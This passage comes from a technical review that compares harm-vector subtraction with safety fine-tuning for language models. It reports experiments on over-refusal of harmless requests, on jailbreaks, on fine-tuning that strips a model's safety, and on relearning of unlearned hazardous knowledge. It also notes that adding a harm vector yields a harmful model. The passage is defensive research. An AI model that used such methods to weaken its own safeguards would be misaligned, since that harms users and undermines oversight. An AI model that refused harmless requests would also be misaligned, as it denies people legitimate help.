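All four merged models kept most of the refusals and lost most or all of the grading. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the refusal vector being four to five times as long as the grading vector in every layer. The two task vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they did not cancel each other out. If two perpendicular vectors have lengths 4.5 and 1, their average has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the longer one and only 0.22 with the shorter. TIES favours large changes even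 more, and where the signs of the two vectors conflicted, it kept the refusal vector's sign 73.5% of the time.

The refusal copy had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading copy on about 9,000. When the team cut the refusal data to 9,000 as well, the large changes in the refusal vector mostly disappeared, but grading did not recover. Accuracy was 10.5% with the plain average and 0.4% with TIES. Only DARE with TIES improved, to 20.0%, but that model refused just 29.2% of jailbreaks. The refusal vector's size is therefore only part of the explanation. A plain average halves the grading vector regardless of the refusal vector's length, and half may be too little to produce grades. Adding half the grading vector to the original model, with no refusal vector, would test this.

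The merged models may have scored so low because they stopped giving grades, while keeping much of their ability to recognise harm. Guessing at random among four grades would be right about a quarter of the time, so a model that scores 0.3% is probably not giving grades. The merged models also still refused jailbreaks three to four times as often as harmless requests. A probe of the kind that Cao and colleagues used on fine-tuned models would show more directly whether the merged models still held information about harm. The study added two vectors and subtracted none, so its main lesson for harm vectors is the practical one that anyone combining several edits should first compare the lengths of their vectors.

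### What a test of refusals must report

A high refusal rate on harmful requests is easy to get. In the revised C-ΔΘ paper, Kasliwal and colleagues also fine-tuned models on harmful requests paired only with refusals. These models refused 93% to 100% of harmful requests, but also 18.6% to 99.2% of harmless ones. Safety fine-tuning normally includes harmless examples to prevent this, so the result mainly shows that the refusal rate on harmful requests can be misleading by itself.

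Youden's J combines the two rates by subtracting the share of harmless requests refused from the share of harmful requests refused. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biology questions, found that Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model it covered but had a J close to zero, so its refusals had little to do with danger. However, a model that refuses 80% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones has the same J, 60 points, as a model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and no harmless ones. Developers may strongly prefer one of these models to the other, so test results should include both rates.

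Before anyone can say that an edit improves refusals, a test should report, for the model before and after the edit:

- **Replies to harmful requests**, with separate shares for clear refusals, harmful answers, harmless replies that do not refuse, and broken text.
- **Refusals of harmless requests**, including innocent questions on the same subjects as the harmful ones and questions that only sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest.
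- **Both refusal rates at several values of λ**, since a single value can make either of two methods look better.

*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two judge models from different families and found that they largely agreed on over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful compliance. A second judge, or a human check of a sample, is therefore most useful for deciding whether non-refusals are harmful.

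## Subtraction compared with safety fine-tuning

Few experiments test subtraction and safety fine-tuning on the same model with the same judge, and the ones described so far had mixed results. Subtraction reduced GPT-2's toxicity at most slightly more than safety fine-tuning did. In customised chat models, safety examples preserved more of the new skills than RESTA did, but sometimes left more harmful answers.

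### Preference vectors

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, made the fullest comparison. They start with a model that follows instructions but has had no dedicated safety training, and with pairs of answers that people have compared for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The method has five steps:

1. Train a copy with DPO to prefer the more harmless answer in each pair. It ends up with weights θ_harmless.
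2. Swap the labels, so that the more harmful answer counts as the preferred one, and train a second copy. It ends up with weights θ_harm.
3. Subtract one from the other: φ_harmless = θ_harmless − θ_harm.
4. Do the same with the judgements of helpfulness to get φ_helpful.
5. Add both differences to the original model, each at a chosen strength η:

θ_new = θ_start + η₁φ_helpful + η₂φ_harmless

Swapping the labels produces the harmful training data without collecting new examples. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, rises to 0.56 in the harmless copy and falls to 0.40 in the harmful one. The difference between the copies is 0.16. Adding it to the starting weight with η = 1 gives 0.66, which is further from 0.50 than the weight in either copy.

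The harmlessness vector contains an ordinary harm vector, since

φ_harmless = (θ_harmless − θ_start) − (θ_harm − θ_start)

The second bracket is τ. Adding φ_harmless therefore combines safety fine-tuning with subtraction, both at the same strength.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on three open models with three to eight billion weights. They compared it with two reinforcement learning methods: Safe RLHF, which rewards helpfulness while limiting harm, and Reward Soup, which trains a separate model for each goal and averages their weights. They also compared it with two versions of DPO. BFPO merges judgements of helpfulness and harm into one ranking, and the other version, which uses a simple rule the team devised, trains the model to prefer the less harmful answer unless both are safe.

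The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o rated helpfulness and harmlessness, and higher scores are better. The refusals are to harmless factual questions, and the times are for eight H100 processors.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless questions refused | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9% | 31 hours |
| Safe RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2% | 19 hours |
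| BFPO | 5.42 | 5.94 | 6.5% | 1 hour |
| Safety-first DPO | 5.60 | 6.53 | 6.7% | 1 hour |
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% | 4 hours |

Preference vectors were nearly as safe as reinforcement learning, with about half the refusals and much less training. The DPO baselines were even faster and refused less, but they were far less safe. The pattern was similar in the other two models. Preference vectors had the highest helpfulness rating in all three, while the reinforcement learning methods had better harmlessness ratings in five of six comparisons.

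Human raters broadly agreed when they ranked answers from four of the methods. They preferred the answer from preference vectors in 77.5% of pairings on helpfulness and 52.2% on harmlessness. On harmlessness, Reward Soup won 58.6% of its pairings and BFPO won 34.1%.

A separate test measured how much subtracting the reversed copies' vectors contributes to harmlessness, which a preference model scored on a scale that can go below zero. On Llama-3.1-8B, safety-first DPO scored −0.45. Adding the vectors from the helpful and harmless copies without subtracting anything scored 1.27, and the full method scored 3.25. So about half of the improvement over safety-first DPO came from training for the two goals separately, and the other half came from subtraction. Subtraction also improved harmlessness in the other two models.

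But the full vector is longer, which could explain part of this. In Llama-3.1-8B, the changes from harmless and harmful training had a cosine similarity of −0.68. If the two changes are equally long, their difference is about 1.8 times as long as either one (√(2 + 2 × 0.68)). A fairer test would add the unsubtracted vectors at a strength of about 1.8. The similarity is also well short of −1, so harmful training does not simply reverse safety training, which is a reason to expect the harmful copy to add something new.

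The strength of each vector, η, was easy to set because helpfulness and harmlessness changed smoothly as the team varied it between −1 and 1. A value of about 1 worked best on held-out data. When the team also added vectors for emotional support and honesty, the smallest model's harmlessness score fell from 3.59 to 2.67, still far above its starting score of −2.27.

The method seems to depend on DPO. With vectors made by reinforcement learning instead, Llama-3.1-8B scored higher on both goals but refused 69.8% of harmless questions. The harmlessness vectors from repeated runs also had an average cosine similarity of only 0.21, compared with 0.999 for DPO. The separate harmless and harmful weight changes were much more consistent, at about 0.9 and 0.88. The two changes probably had a lot in common, so subtracting one from the other removed the stable part and left mostly noise.

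### ProFS and mislabelled data

Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, compared DPO with a weight edit called ProFS. This is a projection and not the subtraction of a task vector. It needs no harmful copy and has no λ. ProFS looks for directions in the model's activations that separate toxic from harmless text, and stops certain weight matrices from writing along them:

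1. Run the model on pairs of toxic and harmless sentences, and subtract the activations for each harmless sentence from those for its toxic partner.
2. Remove the average direction of the harmless sentences, which mostly reflects common words such as "the".
3. Use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the remaining differences.
4. Remove those directions from the output of the feed-forward blocks in the upper half of the model.

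If P is the projection onto the toxic directions, the edited matrix is

W_new = (I − P)W

For example, if the toxic direction is (1, 0) and a matrix would normally output (3, 4), the edited matrix outputs (0, 4). When the team skipped the second step in GPT-2 Medium, perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense.

The table gives toxicity scores on difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. DPO had four times as much data.

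| Model | Original | DPO, 2,000 pairs | ProFS, 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 48.0 | 36.4 | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5 | 36.4 | 30.4 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 33.5 | 24.0 | 26.0 |
| OPT-6.7B | 46.5 | 45.3 | 43.5 |
| GPT-J-6B | 45.3 | 43.7 | 37.4 |

ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO in four of the five models. In GPT-2, five pairs were enough for a visible effect and 50 for a large one. ProFS worsened GPT-2's predictions of ordinary text slightly more than DPO did, raising perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5, compared with 29.9 for DPO. DPO barely changed OPT and GPT-J, which suggests that the default settings the team used did not suit those models.

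Mislabelled data made an even bigger difference. Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and harmless labels in up to half of the pairs. DPO got steadily worse, while ProFS hardly changed. The reason is that singular value decomposition depends on the products of each difference d with itself, and swapping a label only changes d to −d:

(−d)(−d)ᵀ = ddᵀ

When half of the labels are wrong, they carry no information about which sentences are toxic. ProFS can still work because it removes whatever most distinguishes the two sentences in a pair, regardless of which one is labelled toxic. For the same reason, it would remove a useful difference just as readily. Uppaal and colleagues warn that a poor choice of directions can badly damage the model.

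A harm vector lacks this protection because its sign matters. If some of the "harmful" answers in the training data are really refusals, the harmful copy learns to refuse, and subtracting its vector weakens refusals in the edited model.

### Does safety fine-tuning make models forget?

Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, argue that safety fine-tuning is a poor way to repair a customised model because the model forgets its new task. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model for safety, customised it for coding or mathematics with LoRA, and tried several repairs. These included further safety training with DPO and a subtraction method, RESTA, so the paper compares the two approaches directly.

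GPT-3.5 judged safety by comparing each model's answers with those of the model before any safety training. The score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. BeaverTails, like CATQA, is a set of harmful questions.

| Version | Coding, task score | CATQA | BeaverTails | Mathematics, task score | CATQA | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before customising | 1.2% | 76.2 | 52.8 | 8.7% | 76.2 | 52.8 |
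| Customised | 12.8% | 44.9 | −4.3 | 10.3% | 38.0 | −19.6 |
| RESTA | 12.8% | 41.4 | 1.6 | 7.1% | 37.1 | −27.8 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 2.7% | 75.9 | 49.0 | 4.6% | 67.5 | 17.1 |
| Subspace fusion | 12.3% | 78.9 | 33.1 | 10.5% | 60.6 | 5.1 |

Safety fine-tuning caused severe forgetting, erasing nearly all of the gain in coding and leaving the mathematics score well below its level before customisation. But it restored far more safety than RESTA, which made the models slightly less safe on three of the four safety scores. RESTA also caused forgetting, lowering the mathematics score of the LoRA model from 10.3% to 7.1% and that of a smaller, fully fine-tuned model from 15.1% to 2.9%.

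Yi and colleagues' own method, subspace fusion, starts from the aligned model and puts back only part of the change from customisation:

θ_new = θ_safe + m ⊙ (θ − θ_safe)

The mask m holds a number for every weight, near 1 to keep its change and near 0 to undo it, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The method preserved the new skills almost completely but was less safe than safety fine-tuning on three of the four scores. The team learned the mask by running DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, so the method is a restricted form of safety fine-tuning in which training can only choose how much of each earlier change to keep.

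More recent work suggests that forgetting depends on the model and on how much safety training it gets. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* compared six ways of realigning two deliberately weakened chat models and found DPO the most effective overall, although not for models weakened by LoRA. DPO also did the most harm to the models' other abilities, with a clear loss in Llama-3.1 but little change in Gemma-2. Most attempts to weaken Gemma-2 had failed, and further safety training with LoRA made these still-safe versions less safe. The study suggests that DPO may work well because it rewards the difference between a safer and a less safe answer, so the model does not have to copy the exact wording of the examples.

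### Repair with a single example

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, report that one example can be enough to repair a model's safety. They fine-tuned several chat models on database queries mixed with 100 harmful examples, then trained each one for ten passes on a single question about bypassing security checks, paired with a two-sentence refusal. The table gives attack success rates on harmful requests, and the models' scores on the database task before and after the repair.

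| Model | Original | Customised | Repaired | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 96.7% | 0.0% | 97.3 → 97.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.2% | 17.0% | 85.3 → 85.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 99.4% | 10.3% | 99.1 → 99.1 |

All three models became slightly safer than before customisation and kept their new skill. In a test with Llama-2, the repair took about one minute of processor time. Adding more safety examples made the models only a little safer and began to reduce task performance, which may help explain the heavy forgetting that Yi and colleagues saw.

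The choice of example mattered. For Llama-2, a refusal about malware left an attack success rate of 16.4%, but three general refusals each brought it to 0.3% or less. Zhang and colleagues picked their example from 256 candidates with an optimisation procedure that also uses harmful data and data from the task, so the method needs more than one example. A developer could probably write a general refusal instead.

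These results need a check for over-refusal, which may not affect scores on database queries and general exams. A model trained ten times on the same refusal could easily have become too cautious about harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Such a small amount of training can work because the model still has most of what it needs to behave safely. Zhang and colleagues found that the gradient from a safety example is concentrated in a few directions. In four models, the top 20 directions in each gradient matrix accounted for between 86% and 95% of the matrix's squared size. Training on different refusals also changed the weights in similar directions, so one example could have much the same effect as many.

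Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that training on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate of some aligned models from near zero to as much as 85.7%. Inside a model damaged this way, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. Starting the model's reply with a fixed refusal phrase halved the attack success rate without changing any weights. These results agree with Cao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests.

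If ordinary fine-tuning mainly breaks this last step, a repair only has to restore the preference for refusing, not remove harmful knowledge. Safety fine-tuning is well suited to this. Subtracting a harm vector changes much more of the model to reach the same result, which may be why the model so often loses some of its new skill after RESTA.

### Safety training that protects other abilities

Developers can also limit forgetting during safety training. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, do this by restricting the directions in which training can change the weights. They run the model on 1,000 ordinary problems in mathematics, coding and common sense, and collect the inputs to each weight matrix as the columns of a matrix K. A change Δ to the weights leaves the outputs for these inputs untouched if

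ΔK = 0, because then (W + Δ)K = WK

The method, NSPO, uses reinforcement learning with rewards from a safety classifier. Before each update, it removes the part of the gradient that would affect ordinary inputs. Suppose ordinary inputs all point along (1, 0) and the gradient for one output is (0.3, 0.4). NSPO reduces the gradient to (0, 0.4). This update has no effect on ordinary inputs, but still changes the output for a harmful request whose input is (0.6, 0.8). In practice, ordinary inputs have some component in nearly every direction, so the team ignores the directions where those components are weakest.

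The table gives some of the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first two columns show attack success rates, and the others show accuracy on school mathematics and general exams. DPO and BFPO used the full public dataset of safety judgements, and NSPO used 40% of it, about 11,000 examples.

| Version | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.5% | 34.2% | 75.4% | 63.8% |
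| DPO on safety labels | 5.7% | 14.8% | 62.6% | 57.8% |
| BFPO | 4.2% | 29.7% | 78.3% | 64.0% |
| NSPO | 0.2% | 16.8% | 76.4% | 63.6% |

DPO made this model safer but lowered its mathematics score by 13 points. NSPO made it about as safe or safer and left its abilities almost intact. In Qwen2.5-7B, NSPO cut the HarmBench rate from 13.8% to 0.5%, again with no loss in mathematics, whereas DPO raised the rate to 18.3%.

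The other methods may be capable of better results than these baselines show. Safe RLHF raised the Llama model's HarmBench rate from 7.5% to 41.3%, perhaps because the answers in the public dataset were less safe than those the model already gave. None of the 14 benchmarks in the main comparison measures over-refusal, and the safety classifier would score any refusal as safe. Llama's win rate on ordinary instructions fell from 96.2% to 93.2%, a small sign of lost helpfulness.

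NSPO weakens the case for subtraction because it directly addresses the main complaint about safety fine-tuning. But its projection could also improve subtraction. The condition ΔK = 0 does not depend on reinforcement learning, so one could apply the projection to a finished harm vector and subtract only the part that does not change how the model handles ordinary inputs. The condition is close to the one Iurada and colleagues proposed for keeping task vectors from interfering with each other.

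### Fairness between groups

Average scores can hide worse treatment of some groups. In *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025) compared how fairly task arithmetic, full fine-tuning and LoRA fine-tuning treat different groups, but they did not test subtraction. They trained one copy of Llama-2-7B for each gender or racial group in the data to detect hate speech, then added all the resulting task vectors to the original model. They measured how much the groups differed in the share of texts flagged as hateful and in the error rate.

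All three approaches were about equally accurate. Task arithmetic was fairer than full fine-tuning for five of seven gender groups and three of eight racial groups, so neither was consistently fairer. For the gender groups, λ values above about 0.3 generally reduced the differences between groups while keeping accuracy competitive. Adding the vector for men to a finished model reduced the differences between gender groups, but adding the vector for Native Americans increased those between racial groups.

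These results give no reason to think that task arithmetic is inherently less fair than fine-tuning. But they provide little evidence about harm vectors, because training a classifier to recognise hate speech is very different from subtracting a toxicity vector from a chatbot.

### What each method costs

Subtraction requires training a harmful copy of the model, although people often describe the method as training-free. Liang and colleagues can combine their vectors within seconds and without a graphics processor, but only after four DPO runs.

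| Item | Subtraction | Safety fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Harmful questions with harmful answers, about 100 pairs for RESTA | Refusals or pairs of answers, from one example to tens of thousands |
| Training | At least one harmful copy for each original model | One run for each model to be made safe |
| Adjusting the strength | New subtraction and new tests for each λ | New training run and new tests for each setting |
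| Reuse | Same vector for all models fine-tuned from one original | Same examples, but new training each time |
| Access | The model's weights | The weights or a fine-tuning service |

Collecting data takes similar effort for both methods. Subtraction needs harmful answers, which are easy to get from a weakened model, and safety fine-tuning needs refusals, which are easy to write. DPO and preference vectors both need a harmful answer and a refusal for each question.

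Reuse is the strongest economic argument for subtraction. If a harmful copy costs C_harm to train and safety fine-tuning costs C_safe for each customised model, subtraction needs less training once the number of models exceeds

C_harm / C_safe

Subtraction is worthwhile even for a single model when the alternative is to repeat a developer's full safety training. It can save little compared with a one-example repair, which takes about 0.02 processor-hours per model, or two hours for 100 models. Testing the repaired models may well take more processor time than that, and both methods require it.

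A vector may also be less reusable than it seems, because the teams that later tested RESTA had to make new vectors or search for new settings.

Preference vectors can save training time when a developer wants several versions of a model with different balances between helpfulness and harmlessness. The vectors took four hours to train, compared with one hour for each DPO baseline, but each DPO model has a fixed balance. Five versions would take five hours of DPO, whereas the four-hour vectors can produce any number of them. Subtraction makes the most sense when the developer wants to adjust a model's behaviour after training.

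A harm vector also has to be stored safely, unlike a file of refusals for safety fine-tuning, because anyone who adds the vector to the model instead of subtracting it gets a harmful model.

Subtraction requires access to the weights, so customers of a closed model cannot use it, but they can still add safety examples through a fine-tuning service. Zhang and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1, and the attack success rate fell from 12.4% to zero. They used ten copies or variants of a refusal because the service required at least ten examples. The company that owns a closed model could subtract a vector itself. Liang, Yi and their colleagues compared the methods on open models with at most eight billion weights, and their results do not show whether any developer of a leading model uses subtraction.

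## How well the edit holds up under attack and further training

A model edited by subtracting a harm vector can pass an ordinary safety test and still fail later. It may answer harmful requests of a kind that the vector did not cover, or requests disguised by a jailbreak. It may also become harmful again when a customer fine-tunes it, or when someone deliberately retrains it to recover what the edit removed. Researchers have tested models edited this way on new requests and on jailbreaks, but almost all the evidence on later fine-tuning and deliberate recovery comes from other kinds of edit.

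### New kinds of harmful request

RESTA also reduced harmful answers on outside benchmarks and in other languages. In *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested it on a wider range of harms. They made a harm vector from 1,000 harmful questions and answers and subtracted it from three customised versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat. They then asked each model 2,132 harmful questions from 66 categories. Unsafe answers fell from 10.0% to 0.7% in the mathematics model, from 16.9% to 0.4% in the coding model and from 4.7% to 0.6% in the Chinese model.

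The vector's training pairs came from BeaverTails, a broad collection, so they probably covered many of the 66 categories. A stricter test would leave whole categories out of the training data. The earlier evidence on emergent misalignment suggests that subtraction would have less effect on the omitted categories.

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* uses a method closely related to preference vectors to reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In a post of the same name, the researchers write that the effect seems to generalise "quite far" but that they do not know how far. They also warn that the method may remove only misbehaviour that people can detect.

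### Jailbreaks and IRR

Wu and colleagues also tried jailbreaks on their models, which Bhardwaj and colleagues had not done for RESTA. They compared RESTA with their own method, IRR (Identify, Remove, and Recalibrate). IRR uses a harm vector as a guide but does not subtract it. It examines the weight change from customisation, Δ = θ − θ_start, in three steps:

1. Identify the weights that customisation moved in the same direction as harmful training did, so that Δ_i and τ_i have the same sign. Among these, select the ones that matter most for refusing, judged by the average squared gradient on refusals.
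2. Remove the change to each selected weight by resetting it to its value in the original chat model.
3. Recalibrate the remaining changes to make up for lost task performance, using examples from the task.

Suppose customisation raised one weight by 0.05 and another by 0.03, while harmful training raised the first and lowered the second. IRR can undo the 0.05 increase but not the 0.03 increase.

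The team reset 60% of the matching weights in the mathematics model, 10% in the coding model and 80% in the Chinese model. Signs match about half the time by chance, so resetting 80% of the matching weights may undo about 40% of all the changes. When the team chose weights at random, gains in safety usually came with a much greater loss of the new skill, so the signs and gradients help to find the right weights.

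The table gives the share of answers that a judge model rated safe. The original chat model scored almost 100% on direct requests and 83.0% on jailbreaks.

| Customised for | Version | Direct requests | Jailbreaks | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Before repair | 80.1% | 35.3% | 43.1% |
| Mathematics | RESTA | 99.3% | 77.0% | 41.9% |
| Mathematics | IRR | 99.6% | 79.7% | 42.9% |
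| Coding | Before repair | 70.0% | 27.4% | 19.0% |
| Coding | RESTA | 98.8% | 78.6% | 14.9% |
| Coding | IRR | 99.0% | 81.1% | 19.0% |
| Chinese | Before repair | 90.1% | 56.2% | 36.9% |
| Chinese | RESTA | 98.8% | 88.9% | 33.0% |
| Chinese | IRR | 98.8% | 85.3% | 37.1% |

RESTA restored most of the lost resistance to jailbreaks, including about 87% of it in the mathematics model. But that model still gave unsafe answers to 23% of the jailbreaks, compared with less than 1% of direct requests. Much of this weakness was already in the original model, which gave unsafe answers to 17% of them. Both methods made the Chinese model more resistant than the original, though the experiment does not show why.

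IRR's main advantage was in the new skills, especially coding. It led on jailbreaks by only two or three points for the mathematics and coding models, and RESTA did better on the Chinese model. The comparison did not include a model repaired by safety fine-tuning, so it cannot show which approach resists jailbreaks better.

In a harder test, Wu and colleagues mixed 1,000 harmful examples into the mathematics data before customising the model. They report that IRR again made the model safer while keeping more of its mathematical skill than RESTA did. The harmful examples came from the same collection as the harm vector's data, which may have made the repair easier. The model was trained on these examples before the repair, so the experiment does not show whether a repaired model would stay safe if it were later trained on harmful data.

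Jailbreaks seem to work partly because safety depends on a small part of the network. The evidence for this comes from a different kind of edit from task arithmetic. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) trained models to spread their safety over more neurons, which cut the success of some attacks by up to 90%.

### Fine-tuning after the edit

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned their repaired models again. The closest evidence comes from Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, who strengthened a model's safety before others fine-tuned it. LoX (Low-Rank Extrapolation) takes the weight change from safety training and adds more of it:

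θ_new = θ_safe + αP(θ_safe − θ_base)

Here θ_base is the model before safety training, and P keeps only the main directions of the change in each matrix. Without P, this would be the same as subtracting θ_base − θ_safe at λ = α. The base model takes the place of the harmful copy, although nobody trained it to be harmful.

The team gave Llama-2-7B safety training with DPO on 65,600 pairs of answers, then applied LoX with six directions per matrix and α = 1.25. They fine-tuned the model on five datasets and tested it on 100 harmful requests each time. The last column shows the results of leaving the model unedited and mixing a few safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

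| Later fine-tuning data | No defence | LoX | Safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K mathematics | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% | 4% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| Examples of total obedience | 84.3% | 42.3% | 14% |
| Harmful answers | 63% | 9% | 57% |

LoX greatly reduced the damage in every case, and the model still learned its new tasks. After training on GSM8K, it solved 36.5% of the problems with LoX and 37.1% without it. Adding safety examples to the training data worked as well or better on four of the datasets, but failed on the harmful one, where the team added only three. More examples might have worked.

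Perin and colleagues point out that a repair made after fine-tuning is no defence against people who want a harmful model, because they have no reason to apply it. Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data has the same weakness, since whoever runs the fine-tuning must agree to include them. An edit made before release does not depend on their cooperation. LoX suggests that such an edit can survive some later training, but this result may not apply to subtracting a vector made from harmful answers.

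Safety fine-tuning also varies in how well it lasts. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 refusals, which cut the success rate of attacks on it to zero. Further training on 100 harmless Alpaca examples raised the rate to 59.6% with full fine-tuning and 11.0% with LoRA. The full fine-tuning was unusually destructive, since it also cut the model's MMLU score from 63.1% to 47.2%. LoRA did not lower the MMLU score, so the 11.0% is a better guide to the effect of careful customisation. Even with LoRA, though, the rate reached 31.2% after 5,000 examples.

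The safety lost in fine-tuning was easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero in a model trained on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough for a model trained on 5,000. A developer who controls the fine-tuning may therefore care less about how long an edit lasts than about remembering to restore safety afterwards.

### How behaviour returns while the edit remains

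One might expect later training to bring back an old behaviour by reversing the edit. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, found that it can happen almost without any reversal. They edited five chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights so that the models stopped refusing. For three of the models, the edit to each matrix that writes to the main activations was

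W_edit = W − ddᵀW

where d is the direction in the activations linked to refusal. For the other two, they removed only part of this component. They then fine-tuned all five models on ordinary instructions, about 0.1% of which had refusals as answers.

The edit cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%, and fine-tuning then raised it to 61%. Unedited models refused 94% of the time after the same training, so the edit still had some effect. Here a safe behaviour returned, whereas the concern after subtracting a harm vector is that harmful behaviour will return.

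To see whether fine-tuning had reversed the edit, the team measured how strongly the matrices wrote along d before the edit, after it and after fine-tuning:

recovery = (‖dᵀW_later‖ − ‖dᵀW_edit‖) / (‖dᵀW‖ − ‖dᵀW_edit‖)

A recovery of 0 means the edit is intact, and 1 means the original strength has returned. Across 20 runs, which included a second edit that made answers shorter and a second kind of training, recovery averaged 0.004 and never exceeded 0.02. Recovery did not correlate significantly with the return of the behaviour.

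Further training can restore most of a behaviour while barely changing the edited weights, because many weights contribute to one behaviour. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is the sum of 1,000 weights, and an edit lowers one of them by 1. Training that rewards refusals raises all 1,000 equally, because each has the same effect on the sum. Raising each weight by 0.0007 adds 0.7 to the sum. This reverses 70% of the edit's effect on the behaviour, but only 0.07% of the change to the edited weight.

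Glass and colleagues did not identify which parts of their models brought refusals back, but they found that the kind of training mattered. When they used reinforcement learning on different data, the refusal rate stayed at 7%. They attribute the difference to how strongly the training worked against the edit, since the instruction data contained written refusals, while reinforcement learning only gave low scores to harmful answers. The two experiments also differed in other settings, so they do not prove this explanation.

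Part of the finding should also apply to harm vectors. A model edited this way could become harmful again while the edit remains in its weights, so checking for the edit would not be enough. But a harm vector changes far more of the weights than an edit along one direction does. If subtraction lowers each of the 1,000 weights in the example by 0.001, and later training raises each by 0.0007, that training reverses 70% of the edit and 70% of its effect.

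Harmful training data would be especially likely to reverse a subtraction, because ordinary fine-tuning on similar data produced the harm vector in the first place. For a later weight change Δ_later, the share reversed is

r = (Δ_later · τ) / (λ‖τ‖²)

For example, if Δ_later is as long as the subtracted vector λτ and the cosine similarity between them is 0.1, then r is 0.1. Two projects make similar measurements. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracks how far a model drifts towards dangerous directions during fine-tuning, and the weight-steering team compares later weight changes with the vector for a behaviour. Applying either measurement to a model after subtraction would show whether fine-tuning reverses the edit or restores the behaviour through other weight changes.

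### A geometric account of lost safety

Harmless training data has no obvious reason to push a model towards harm. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that it does so because of curvature. If a model starts at its safest point, a small weight change Δ reduces its safety by about

loss of safety ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

The matrix F, called the Fisher information, measures how sharply the probabilities of safe answers change as the weights move in each direction. Springer and colleagues prove that fine-tuning damages safety under three conditions:

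- Safety depends mainly on a few directions in the weights, and is very sensitive to them.
- Fine-tuning begins almost perpendicular to these directions, so it looks harmless.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning error bends the path towards them.

After training for a time t, the weight change is approximately

Δ ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg

where g is the initial gradient of the fine-tuning error and H describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first term hardly touches the sensitive directions, but the second can, and it grows with t². Since the loss of safety depends on the square of the movement, it grows with t⁴. If it were 0.01 after ten steps, it would be 0.16 after 20 and 0.81 after 30. This could explain why a model's safety sometimes seems to fail suddenly.

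The proof covers only early training and assumes that the model starts out perfectly safe, although weaker assumptions also suffice. The experiments do not test the fourth-power law. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 1.7 billion and 3 billion weights, and measured how much each weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. This overlap distinguished most of the dangerous datasets from the safe ones with full fine-tuning, but did not clearly distinguish them with LoRA. Springer and colleagues call the damage inevitable under their conditions, but those conditions may not always hold. LoRA training on mathematics barely changed the larger model's harmfulness score, which went from 1.11 to 1.10.

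Guo and colleagues provide some indirect support. They selected the harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, but training on 100 of these still raised the attack success rate above 52%, so avoiding an obvious conflict at the start was not enough to preserve safety. However, Ponkshe and colleagues found that the main alignment directions are not specific to safety, which casts doubt on whether a developer could protect safety by preventing changes along a few of them.

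The account also suggests a possible weakness of subtraction. The fourth-power law applies where safety is at its peak, so small movements in any direction barely reduce it. Subtraction moves the model to a point that training did not produce, where safety may be on a slope. On a slope, safety changes in proportion to the distance moved, so the loss could grow with t² and begin sooner. Fine-tuning could also move the model up the slope and make it safer. Perin and colleagues report that LoX moved their model to a flatter region, where changes to the weights did less damage, so an edit that extrapolates does not necessarily leave the model fragile.

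### Recovering what the edit removed

The hardest of the four tests is a deliberate attempt to recover what was unlearned. Researchers usually retrain the model briefly on related material, then test it on questions left out of that training. If the correct answers return quickly, most of the knowledge was probably still in the model.

Unlearned capabilities often return with further training. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tests several well-known unlearning methods on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. None prevented relearning once the researchers had tried enough training settings. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), modest retraining raised the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU by 27 points. Models that unlearning had ruined recovered little, so a broken model can appear resistant to relearning.

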